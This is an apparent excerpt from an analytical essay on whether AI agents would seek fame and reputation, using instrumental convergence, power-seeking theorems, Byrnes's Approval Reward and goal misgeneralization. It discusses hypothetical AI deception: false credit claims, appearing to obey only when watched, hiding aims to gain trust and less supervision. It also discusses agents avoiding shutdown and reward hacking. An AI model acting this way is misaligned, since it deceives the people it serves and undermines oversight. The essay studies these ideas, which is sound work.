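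Häggström's version of the objection, which Dung also discusses, relies on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. If both views are right and the moral truths are knowable, a superintelligence would know them and be motivated to act on them. If seeking fame were wrong, it would therefore have a motive to stop. Dung answers that internalism only restricts what counts as a genuine moral judgement. An agent could still say "vanity is wrong" and keep seeking fame, and internalists would deny that it had made the judgement sincerely.

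### Writing the goal down

A designer who is content with a proxy has an easy job. For the agent that recruits blood donors, the utility function could be

U = number of times the agent's name appears in newspapers

and a short program could calculate it. Followers and citations are just as easy to count. Fame takes more. As a utility function, it becomes

U = number of people p such that p has never dealt with the agent, p believes that the agent did some deed d, and p thinks better of the agent because of d

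To use this function, the agent has to represent itself. If a newspaper praises "the blood service's clever software", the agent must work out whether the praise refers to it or to the booking system. The designer also has to decide whether credit given to one copy or version counts for the others.

The agent also has to represent other minds, because it cannot observe beliefs directly and has to infer them from what people say and do. People can be polite, joking or mistaken. The word "because" means that the agent has to represent people's reasons too. Someone recognises the agent for its work if they think well of it because it doubled the number of donors in their town, but not if they just like its logo or have confused it with another agent.

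The utility function doesn't require the agent to have done the deed, so the agent could satisfy it by falsely claiming other people's achievements. The designer could add "and the agent did d", but the agent would then have to keep track of its real record as well as its reputation. The designer could instead ask the agent to deserve recognition, whether or not anyone recognises it. That would remove the incentive to deceive people, but someone would have to specify what counts as merit.

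The designer of a language agent can avoid all this by writing "become famous for your work" in its instructions. The underlying model has learned from human text how people use the word "famous", so it can probably tell many of these cases apart. But the designer has not decided which definition the agent will follow, and may find out only when two of them conflict.

### How a proxy can rise without recognition

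Each of the usual counts can go up without anyone crediting the agent with anything:

| Proxy | A way to raise it without being recognised |
|---|---|
| Mentions of the agent's name | Annoy people until they complain about it by name, or adopt a name that is already a common word |
| Followers | Create fake accounts that follow the agent |
| Citations | Publish many papers that cite one another, or make a mistake that others cite in order to correct it |
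| Average rating | Ask for ratings only from people who are already pleased |
| People who say they have heard of the agent | Put its name on every bus without saying what it has done |

The designer can try to fix these problems. Counting only accounts that belong to real people would exclude the fake followers, but the agent could still pay real people to follow it. Counting only favourable mentions would exclude the complaints, but it would include advertisements the agent bought. The counts can also miss real recognition, such as when a donor tells her family how well the agent handled her fear of needles.

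Agents trained by reward do find such gaps. Dung notes that AI systems playing video games frequently discover a way to collect reward without playing as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. An agent with fake followers would be in a similar position. If its terminal goal is the number of followers, it has made no mistake, and the mismatch is between that goal and what the designer wanted. (A designer can also make the error of rewarding a useful means as if it were an end.)

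A more exact reward may be harder to learn from. Dung mentions that reinforcement learning needs rewards that are not too sparse. An unknown agent rewarded only for fame might act for years without receiving any reward, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Its designer would be tempted to reward earlier signs of success, such as the first hundred followers, but these are the easiest proxies to fake.

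### Approval as a reward in the human brain

People come to want credit and admiration without anyone writing them a utility function. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) offers a hypothesis about how this happens. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner whose reward function contains dozens of innate drives, so that pain, for example, brings negative reward and eating when hungry brings positive reward. He calls one part of this function Approval Reward.

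In his account, Approval Reward is strongest when a person and someone else, whom he calls Zoe, are interacting and paying attention to each other. The person receives positive reward if Zoe seems to feel good and negative reward if she seems to feel bad. Over time, the person comes to want Zoe to like them and what they are doing. How much her reaction matters depends on whether the person sees her as a friend and how important she seems. Thirteen-year-olds, for instance, often copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

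The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones in which Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think. The imagined version is weaker but always available. Byrnes suspects that it occurs thousands of times a day, and he identifies the resulting feeling as pride. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph. An imagined audience can also be very large or consist of strangers, so the same mechanism could perhaps produce a wish for fame.

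Credit-seeking follows because people tend to have feelings about whoever has helped or harmed them. If someone solves a problem for Zoe, she is pleased while thinking of that person, who finds her pleasure rewarding. Being blamed is unpleasant for the same reason. Byrnes thinks this can make people genuinely helpful, but can also lead them to lie, flatter and compete for credit.

Prestige-seeking arises when people are pleased to see someone they like or admire, rather than pleased by a particular act, and being that person is rewarding. In other theories, prestige is the goal behind all of this behaviour, so someone who brings Zoe good news does so to rise in her esteem. Byrnes thinks Zoe's happiness is immediately rewarding to that person and any gain in esteem is incidental. He admits that the two theories predict more or less the same behaviour, so we can't tell which is right just by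 watching people deliver good news.

Approval Reward may also influence whether people admit to wanting recognition. Byrnes argues that the desires people endorse in themselves are mostly ones that would impress their friends and idols. Someone whose friends despise vanity could therefore enjoy being admired but wish they did not. A utility function that only counts admirers would not produce this conflict.

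### Why status may be too abstract to be innate

Byrnes also argues that evolution could not have made status itself an innate goal. In his view, the cortex learns all its concepts from experience and stores them without labels. A piece of knowledge might be "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", held with a certain confidence. One of these patterns may come to represent the fact that Jun has just said that Xiu finds you cute. Genes cannot refer to that pattern because it does not exist until you have learned it.

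He thinks genes can build simple detectors for things such as faces, speech sounds and the way people walk. An innate social drive has to start from signals like these. Status-seeking, credit-seeking and norm-following would then be separate results of one drive, and none would be a means to another. As evidence, he points out that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Pride in front of an imagined audience explains this better than a desire for future status does.

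The argument depends on Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, whereas a tradition in evolutionary psychology allows for much more specific innate machinery. Even if he is right about the brain, the limitation on genes may not apply to engineers, who can examine a model after it has learned its concepts and could try to find the one for status and attach a reward to it. Current methods might not be precise enough for this. Arghal and colleagues' decoder was imprecise even about the walls of a simple maze, and other people's opinions are much harder to decode.

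### A reward button and the wish to be noticed

Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with a simple way of training a robot to follow rules, in which the owner secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice the robot obeying. He predicts that the robot would develop a desire to be noticed following the rules, rather than pride in following them, and would be ruthless and deceptive underneath.

To see why this might happen, suppose the robot follows the rules 100 times and the owner sees 40 of them. Obeying led to reward 40% of the time, but obeying in view of the owner led to reward every time. If the owner also pressed the button a few times when the robot only appeared to obey, then appearing to obey while the owner watched would predict reward even better than obeying did. A learner that comes to want whatever best predicts reward will want the owner to see it apparently obeying, and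 will have no reason to obey when alone.

It matters that the button is hidden, because Byrnes expects that a robot that could see it would want it pressed and would eventually seize it. When the button is hidden, the robot's goal concerns the owner's attention instead. This is still not a desire for recognition, because the robot could be satisfied with being seen even if the owner thought no better of it.

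In this account, humans differ because their reward function responds to their thoughts as well as to what happens around them. Someone who follows a rule while alone can imagine a friend's approval and be rewarded at once, so the 60 unobserved occasions can be rewarded too. Byrnes says the reward functions of existing reinforcement learning agents almost never work this way. He expects future agents of that type to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, and says nobody yet knows how to do so. He treats language models separately because they imitate people and so show some of the same behaviour.

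The difference would matter most in a very powerful agent. In an imaginary debate, Byrnes has a pessimist argue that a superintelligence that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them, then alter their brains so they could admire it even more. His optimist replies that people also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Pride of this kind gives an agent no reason to manipulate its audience, but the utility function for fame gives it one unless the designer excludes beliefs the agent produced through manipulation.

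### Objections to the hypothesis

Approval Reward remains a hypothesis. Byrnes proposes that groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce it, but acknowledges that nobody has identified them yet. Commenters on Byrnes's post raised several other problems.

Byrnes used approval to explain why people save up for a car, claiming that they feel proud of the plan from the beginning. One reader objected that if approval can explain that, it is hard to say what it could not explain. Another suggested that the pleasure comes from progress towards a goal. In reinforcement learning terms, the saver has reached a state with a higher value, whether or not anyone approves. Byrnes replied that approval is only one of many drives, and gave the example of a hungry person who drives off to buy food despite being embarrassed about it. Approval cannot explain that trip, but the example does not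 provide a general way to tell which actions approval does explain, so the first reader's objection still has some force.

Other readers worried that an agent could cheat. One reported that they began to feel proud of selfish acts after replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they had chosen. This single personal account could have other explanations, but it fits the hypothesis. It suggests that an artificial agent with an imagined audience might choose one that approves of everything it does.

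Approval also works as a reward only if the agent cares who is approving. One reader pointed out that people do not mind whether birds like their choice of lunch, and an advanced AI might be just as indifferent to people's opinions. Byrnes answered that this would depend on exactly how programmers built the reward. For fame, the designer would at least have to specify whose recognition counts, because otherwise an agent could meet the goal by becoming famous among copies of itself.

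The last objection is that people may learn to seek approval. One reader argued that doing what one's community approves of is a sensible general strategy in an unpredictable world. For example, someone who tips a waiter they never expect to see again might need that waiter's help later. Byrnes responded that approval-seeking appears early in life, varies in strength between people, and persists when people know it won't benefit them. Its early appearance is weaker evidence than it seems, because small children depend on adults for everything and have plenty of opportunity to learn that approval benefits them.

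Byrnes doubts that a future AI without such a drive would learn to seek approval in the same way. A clever agent may adopt a rule of thumb because it usually helps, but will drop the rule wherever it does not. For example, his own rule is to wear boots in the snow, but now that he understands why boots help, he sometimes leaves them at home. Many people, however, still care about approval when they know it will bring them nothing, which is what he would expect of an innate reward. One would also expect this if they had first sought approval for its benefits and later come to want it for its own sake.

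## How planning turns attention and acceptance into means

An agent that doesn't value anyone's opinion can still work hard to be noticed, because attention may be a step in its plan. In means-ends reasoning, a planning method in AI, the agent starts from its goal, finds what blocks it, and makes removing that obstacle a sub-goal. If something blocks the sub-goal too, the agent repeats the process until it reaches something it can do at once. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built this method into the General Problem Solver, one of the earliest AI programs, in the late 1950s.

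The agent that recruits blood donors might start from the fact that most people delete its messages because they have never heard of the sender. It then adopts the sub-goal of becoming known. A newspaper article would help, but the newspaper needs a story, which the agent can write today. So it drafts a press release about itself, although its instruction mentions only donors.

Acceptance can become a sub-goal in the same way. Suppose the agent finds many of its donors on a neighbourhood forum, and the moderator begins to delete its posts. The agent now needs her to leave them up, whether or not she likes them. It needs approval only if its plan depends on people acting on a good opinion of its work, and recognition only if they check who did the work. For example, a hospital might share its mailing list only with an agent that it credits with successful campaigns elsewhere.

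### When an audience is worth four days

Seeking attention takes time that the agent could spend recruiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that it recruits 10 donors a day while it is unknown. If it spends 4 days gaining an audience, it recruits nobody during those days but 30 a day afterwards. Which plan is better depends on how long the campaign lasts:

| Length of campaign | Donors if it recruits from the start | Donors if it gains an audience first |
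|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 50 | 30 |
| 6 days | 60 | 60 |
| 10 days | 100 | 180 |

In a five-day campaign, an agent that cares only about donors ignores publicity. In a ten-day campaign the same agent seeks it. If the agent recruits *a* donors a day without an audience and *b* with one, and needs *d* days to gain it, the audience is worth having when the campaign lasts longer than

d × b / (b − a)

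days. Here that is 4 × 30 / 20, or 6.

The 4 days of publicity may fail to produce an audience. If they succeed with probability *p*, and the agent otherwise goes back to recruiting 10 a day, the campaign's break-even length rises to 4 + 2/*p* days, which is 8 days when *p* is one half. In a ten-day campaign, the agent should try for an audience only if its chance of success is better than one in three.

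The choice also depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards. Many agents multiply a reward by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each day of delay. If the campaign never ends, recruiting from the start is worth 10/(1 − γ), while gaining an audience first is worth 30γ⁴/(1 − γ). Gaining an audience first is better only if γ⁴ is greater than one third, so γ must be above about 0.76. An agent that values tomorrow's donors a quarter less than today's (γ = 0.75) would therefore never spend the 4 days gaining an audience, even with unlimited time.

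The agent also drops the sub-goal if it learns that the sub-goal doesn't serve its goal. Suppose that 2 days into a 10-day campaign, it learns that people who have heard of it are no more likely to give blood than people who haven't. Finishing the publicity would leave 6 days to recruit 10 donors a day, for a total of 60, while returning to recruitment at once would leave 8 days, for a total of 80. The 2 days already spent don't affect the choice, because neither option recovers them.

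Acceptance often helps an agent much sooner than attention does, because losing acceptance can stop the agent's work. Suppose a moderator's ban cuts recruitment from 10 donors a day to 2, and the agent could end the ban by spending half a day rewriting its posts to fit the forum's rules. Rewriting them gains more donors overall if more than five-eighths of a day remains in the campaign. So even an impatient agent on a short campaign, with no use for an audience, would probably do what the moderator asks.

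### Sub-goals that suit many goals

The press release depended on one instruction and a particular set of obstacles, but some sub-goals may be useful for so many terminal goals that one can predict them without knowing the agent's goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, another companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel.

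In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have several "basic drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve and protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that one has to resist. Few people feel a drive to file a tax return, for example, even though doing so is useful for almost any goal a person has in a modern society.

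Bostrom lists five such goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The case for survival is the easiest to see. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The task gives the robot a reason to stay switched on, even if it does not fear death or enjoy existing.

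All five have exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain once it has fixed itself to a rock. A software agent that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives. An agent that arrives after others have taken all the available resources may find nothing worth acquiring. Even where the reasons apply, Bostrom thinks they make an agent's sub-goals predictable but not its actions, since a clever agent may find unexpected methods.

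Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists reputation. Bostrom does mention status, but as one of the ends for which people accumulate wealth. With its press release, the recruiting agent reverses that order and seeks status as a means.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom's argument is informal, and much depends on how wide a "wide range" of goals is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version. It models a world with a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. At each step, the agent's action takes it to a state. The agent always follows a policy that maximises its total discounted reward.

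They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state is the value that a perfect agent could expect from it, averaged over the reward functions the agent might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and R(s) is the reward in s itself. Subtracting R(s) makes power measure only what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

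To illustrate the definition, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor leading to three rooms. It can never leave shutdown, or a room once it has entered. Each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. The corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three, because the agent can choose the best room. More options therefore mean more power, even though the example doesn't specify what is in the rooms.

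Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, after a suitable relabelling of states, then the first state gives the agent at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be the best action, under a further condition about which states the agent can reach by other routes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces these tendencies to symmetries in the environment, not to any assumption that machines resemble people.

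The claim about "most reward functions" means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states, the larger set of options is at least as good a choice in at least half of the shuffled versions. In the example, suppose that shutdown and the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Shutdown is best in the 6 of the 24 possible orders that give it the reward of 4, and avoiding shutdown is best in the other 18. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only 1% of orders.

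*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the earlier general result. It raises the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters for a small example that Turner and colleagues had used. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this kind would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

### From the theorem to real agents

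"Most" therefore counts ways of shuffling rewards, not agents that anyone is likely to build. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes this his central objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. His example is an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of another state would often produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but the real agent has the original values, so it shuts itself down. To predict behaviour from the theorem, someone would have to show that slightly different design or training could easily have produced the shuffled versions.

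Thorstad also shows that much depends on how the states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents harmless. One could object that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, but that means abandoning the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

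Applying the theorem to fame raises the same problem. Suppose a modeller gives the recruiting agent three permanent outcomes: famous and admired, famous and disliked, or unknown. Two of the three involve fame, so most shuffles of the rewards favour becoming famous. Another modeller divides "unknown" into working unnoticed in the north, the south or the west of the town. The agent and the town are the same, but now three of the five outcomes leave the agent unknown, so most shuffles favour staying unknown.

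Thorstad's other objections concern the use of these results to argue that AI may permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Avoiding shutdown or keeping options open is much less than seeking control of the world, and an agent might keep its options open for a harmless purpose, such as saving the whales.

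The point about reputation does not depend on the catastrophic claim. The recruiting agent's press releases would be interesting even if it only ever sought a modest local following. But here too, an agent does not necessarily pursue something because it would be useful. It might know that a false story about a dying child would bring it an audience, and reject the idea because it also values honesty.

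*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier paper, adds that the theorems almost entirely leave out designers and moral understanding. What matters in practice is how agents behave after people have tried to choose their goals well. Thorstad also objects that the agents in these arguments are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they should not. In the 2026 paper, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure faster. It answered no and gave moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task, but this one suggests that such an agent could have the relevant concepts.

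*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to examine instrumental convergence in an agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow supposes that someone picks her desires at random, and asks whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others. He finds that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later. He does not find a bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources.

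One reader objected that a single choice is little evidence about sub-goals, which are meant to put an agent in a better position later. Gallow's finding about later choices avoids this objection. The same reader made a more serious objection, that Gallow's models contain no actions comparable to acquiring resources. A model without resources cannot show that resources are useless. Gallow's result is best read as a limit on what follows from rationality alone. Predicting that an agent will seek money or an audience also requires facts about the world that make these things useful.

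One of Gallow's biases favours fame and another counts against it. An audience can give an agent more choices later, since someone with many followers can call on them for many purposes. But publicity also leaves a great deal to chance, because journalists may mock a press release and strangers may spread a false version of it.

### Does reputation belong on the list?

In *Superintelligence 10* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that his list of sub-goals omits several that are useful to humans. One is social status, which helps people with all kinds of goals and would seem to help an AI in a human's situation too. She guesses that Bostrom left these out because he was thinking of an AI more powerful than the rest of the world combined, to which other people's opinions would hardly matter.

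Her argument for including them is based on trade. If other agents have what an agent needs, it is useful to own things they value, even if the agent has no other use for those things. Money is the obvious example, but social influence can also be exchanged for many kinds of help. Trade also makes others act as if they shared an agent's goals. A newspaper editor who doesn't care about blood can still bring in donors if the agent gives her an interesting story.

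Grace also distinguishes usefulness across goals from usefulness across situations. A warehouse full of corn serves almost any goal, but mainly for someone who expects a catastrophe and who eats corn or can sell it. Reputation can likewise serve very different terminal goals, but only when other people or agents control something the agent needs and decide whether to provide it partly by what they think of the agent.

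The recruiting agent meets both conditions, because only people can give blood and they are more likely to answer a sender they know. An agent that wants to count the sand on a beach may need nothing from anyone, or it may need only the owner's permission. If the owner sells tickets to anyone, the agent needs her acceptance but gains nothing from a good reputation. Bostrom gives a case in which reputation matters to agents with many different goals, because potential partners will turn down useful deals with an agent they can't trust to keep its side.

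For recognition to become a means as well, the credit must go to this agent in particular. The recruiting agent can often rely on the blood service's reputation, so people need to trust the service but don't need to know which program wrote the message. But if the service ran three recruiting agents and each month kept only the one it credited with the most donors, the agent would need recognition to stay in use and continue recruiting. It would then have a reason to sign its work, and perhaps to claim donors whom another agent had persuaded.

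Even when the conditions hold, an agent has to weigh reputation against other means to its goal. Grace makes this point about intelligence, which would seem useful for almost everything. Adults spend little effort on increasing theirs because other activities usually help them more. Similarly, an agent with a good reputation among donors may gain more by opening an evening clinic than by giving another interview. An agent may also need only a limited amount of acceptance. Once the moderator leaves its posts up, being more welcome on the forum brings no further donors.

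Bostrom suggests that even an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made them correctly, as long as doing so had no drawbacks for it. Public attention, by contrast, rarely comes without drawbacks, because the people who give it can also interfere with the agent.

For these reasons, reputation belongs on a list of convergent goals for agents that have to work among people who can refuse to deal with them. Most software agents now in use are in that position because they depend on human owners, customers or websites. The prediction is weaker for an agent that can take what it needs. It is also weaker for recognition than for acceptance, since an agent often needs only permission.

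### When obscurity serves better

In a model with one agent and a passive world, an extra option can never make the agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. But other people may change their behaviour when they learn that an agent exists, and the agent cannot ignore that change. Bostrom makes a similar qualification about information. In standard models information never has negative value, but those models assume, among other things, that other agents cannot see inside the agent that has the information.

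An agent whose goal is to test restaurants by booking tables like an ordinary customer has a reason to avoid publicity, even though it depends on the restaurants to serve it. If restaurants recognise it, they will give it their best waiter, and its reports will be useless. An agent that looks for tax fraud may want people to know that someone is checking, but not how it chooses which accounts to examine.

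Obscurity also helps when others would oppose the agent's plans. Thorstad remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by telling people so. Such a system might still want a good reputation, because a trusted agent gets more access and less supervision. It would then seek recognition for its useful work and hide its aims. An observer who looked only at how much publicity an agent seeks could not tell this system from an honest agent that needs customers.

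Obscurity can be more useful at some stages of a plan than at others. The recruiting agent might do well to test its first clumsy messages on a few people who do not know its name, since a bad first impression could lead people to block it, and becoming famous later would not bring them back. Publicity is hard to undo, so an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to delay it until it knows what people will think.

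### The limits on an instrumental goal

An agent that seeks a reputation only as a means will also be careful about how it gets one. In January 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued that instrumental goals are friendlier than terminal goals because an agent pursuing them has a reason not to spoil the rest of its plan. In their example, a baker fetching cocoa also looks after the eggs and the oven.

The recruiting agent faces such a limit. Suppose it has its audience and recruits 30 donors a day. By promising gifts that will never arrive, it could recruit 45 in one day, but people would find out and only 5 a day would come after that. The lie would gain 15 donors that day and lose 25 on each day that followed, so honesty is the better plan if even one more day remains. But an agent that valued being talked about for its own sake might welcome the scandal.

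On the last day of the campaign, however, the lie does not harm the agent's plan. The agent will not use its reputation again, so it has no reason to protect it, just as the baker no longer needs the oven once the cake is done. The limits on an instrumental goal also protect only what the agent's own plan needs. The baker has no reason to leave cocoa in the shop for other customers unless annoying them would put the cake at risk.

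Bostrom's warning about relying on instrumental goals is the strongest reply to Wentworth and Lorell. He imagines an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because that is currently the best way to get more digits. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, for example because it has become more powerful, it will turn on people at once.

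Part of Wentworth and Lorell's argument still holds despite this reply. If an agent pursues reputation only as a means, people can influence how it does so by changing what reputation is good for. Bostrom accepts that people might be able to arrange a situation in which acting morally is the agent's best route to its goal, as long as the situation lasts. The blood service could do this on a small scale by checking whether the gifts arrived and letting the agent run the next campaign only if they did.

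## How learning gives value to a means and keeps it after its purpose is gone

People can steer an agent by changing what reputation is good for, but only if the agent stops seeking reputation once reputation is no longer useful. A planner does stop, because it recalculates the value of each means every time it plans. An agent that learns from reward may instead store a value for a means, and can keep that value after the means stops being useful. Psychologists studied this kind of learning in animals long before engineers built it into machines.

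### Clicks and poker chips

Many dog trainers use a clicker. The click means nothing to a new dog, but once food has followed it often enough, the dog will work to hear it. Psychologists call the click a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that strengthens behaviour because food or another basic reward has regularly followed it. B. F. Skinner demonstrated this in the 1930s with rats that had come to expect food after a click. They learned to press a lever that produced the click but no food, though after a while they stopped pressing it.

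In the same decade, John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that dispensed grapes. The chimpanzees then worked to earn chips. Given a choice, they took chips that bought grapes over brass discs that bought nothing, so they did not just like collecting small round objects.

Skinner's rats pressed a lever to get a click that had only ever been a sign of food. The lever was new to them, so they were not repeating an old routine. Being noticed could work like the click for an artificial agent, if donors regularly came forward after it was noticed.

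### A chain from attention to a donor

Temporal-difference learning is a standard method in reinforcement learning that shows how value spreads from a reward back to the events before it. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′ and receives a reward r, it adjusts its estimate of the value of s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and r + γV(s′) is what the agent now has reason to expect from s. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards that figure. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is zero when the old estimate equals that figure.

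Suppose that every episode goes the same way for the agent that recruits blood donors. People notice the agent, they hear its appeal, and then someone gives blood, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. Both state values start at 0, and the agent updates them in the order it visits the states.

In the first episode, attention leads to a state that the agent still values at 0, so the value of attention stays at 0. The appeal leads to the reward, and its value rises to 0.5. In the second episode, attention leads to a state worth 0.5, so its value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The values continue like this:

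| Episode | Value of attention | Value of the appeal being heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

After *n* episodes, the value of attention is 0.9 × [1 − (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ], which tends to 0.9. The designer never assigned any reward to attention, but the agent comes to value it almost as highly as a donation.

Animal brains seem to do something similar. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and a prediction error would shift in the same way.

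The high value for attention, 0.9, is a forecast of reward, and it is accurate as long as the appeal brings in donors. It does not yet mean that attention has been promoted from a means to an end.

### When the donors stop coming

Now suppose that people still notice the agent and hear its appeal, but no longer give blood. The reward is 0 from then on. If the agent keeps learning, both values fall:

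| Episodes without reward | Value of attention | Value of the appeal being heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.063 |

The value of attention starts to fall one episode later than the value of the appeal. When the agent updates attention in the first episode, the next state still looks as good as ever, and the disappointment comes only afterwards. In a chain of ten states, the first would keep its full value for nine episodes. (An agent that updated its states in reverse order would avoid this delay.)

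Engineers often switch learning off before they release a system. If they have done so, the value of attention stays at 0.9 however many appeals fail.

Suppose the agent can also write to former donors, which has a value of 0.5. A planner that learns that appeals no longer bring donors recalculates attention's value as 0.9 × 0 = 0 and immediately writes to former donors instead. The agent that is still learning seeks attention three more times before attention's value drops below 0.5. The agent with fixed values seeks attention indefinitely.

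The learning agent also keeps some of the value it gave to being noticed. Once it has switched to former donors, it no longer visits that state, so it stops correcting the state's value, which remains at 0.45. If the former donors tire of letters and their value falls to 0.4, the agent will go back to seeking attention, even though attention is now worth nothing.

An agent that has stopped learning is not always this rigid. A language model with fixed weights, for example, can still adjust when told that appeals have stopped working. Rigidity depends on whether the agent recalculates an action's value from current facts or looks up a stored number.

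Some agents do both. Many game-playing programs, for example, search a few moves ahead and then use a stored estimate to judge the positions they reach. Suppose the recruiting agent worked this way, and its search went no further than being noticed. If the blood service blocked its newspaper interviews, it would use its full planning ability to find other ways to be noticed, without checking whether being noticed still helped it recruit. It would then pass the behavioural test for a promoted goal, although its reward function had never changed. But an engineer could end its interest in attention by letting the search run two steps further. We would not expect that to work if the agent wanted attention for its own sake.

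### Rats and spoiled food

Animals show both patterns, and researchers usually tell them apart using outcome devaluation. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then put some of the rats off the pellets by giving them an injection that made them ill after eating them. When they returned the rats to the lever, they supplied no pellets.

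The test has to leave out the pellets because if pressing still produced the unpleasant food, the rats could gradually learn to stop, like the recruiting agent whose values fade. Without pellets, a rat can press less than the healthy rats only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. The rats with spoiled food did press less, so they were acting more like planners.

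Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 did not, which suggests that longer training had made pressing a habit. Long training does not always have this effect, and researchers have often failed to reproduce it in people.

A habit attaches to one action, so these rats do not show a promotion. Skinner's type of experiment can come closer to showing one. John Parkinson and his colleagues reported in 2005 that rats learned a new response to produce a food signal even after the experimenters had devalued the food. The signal had apparently kept enough value of its own to support new behaviour. The attachment may still have faded later, since a conditioned reinforcer usually loses its power if nothing follows it.

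### Keys and chests

The best-known demonstration in an artificial agent comes from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), later renamed *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent plays a video game set in a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it and uses up one key to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests, so a key is purely a means.

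During training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys. The agent played 200 million steps across 100,000 different levels. Koch and colleagues then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, keeping the rules and the reward the same.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use at most half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Its average score was much lower than in training, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from this error, because the two kinds of maze may not have offered the same maximum score.

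Stored value helps explain the mistake. Each key opens only one chest, so when there are fewer keys than chests, every additional key makes one more reward possible and it makes sense to collect them all. When chests are scarcer, the agent needs only enough keys for the chests that remain. An agent trained only where keys are scarce has little opportunity to learn this.

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent might settle on keys because they come up more often than opened chests, so they signal progress more often. They also list other conditions that make an agent more likely to learn a substitute for the real goal, including when the substitute is simpler or the real reward is hard to predict without it. Attention meets several of these conditions for a recruiting agent, since people notice the agent far more often than they give blood, and a view count is easier to read than a donor's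 intentions.

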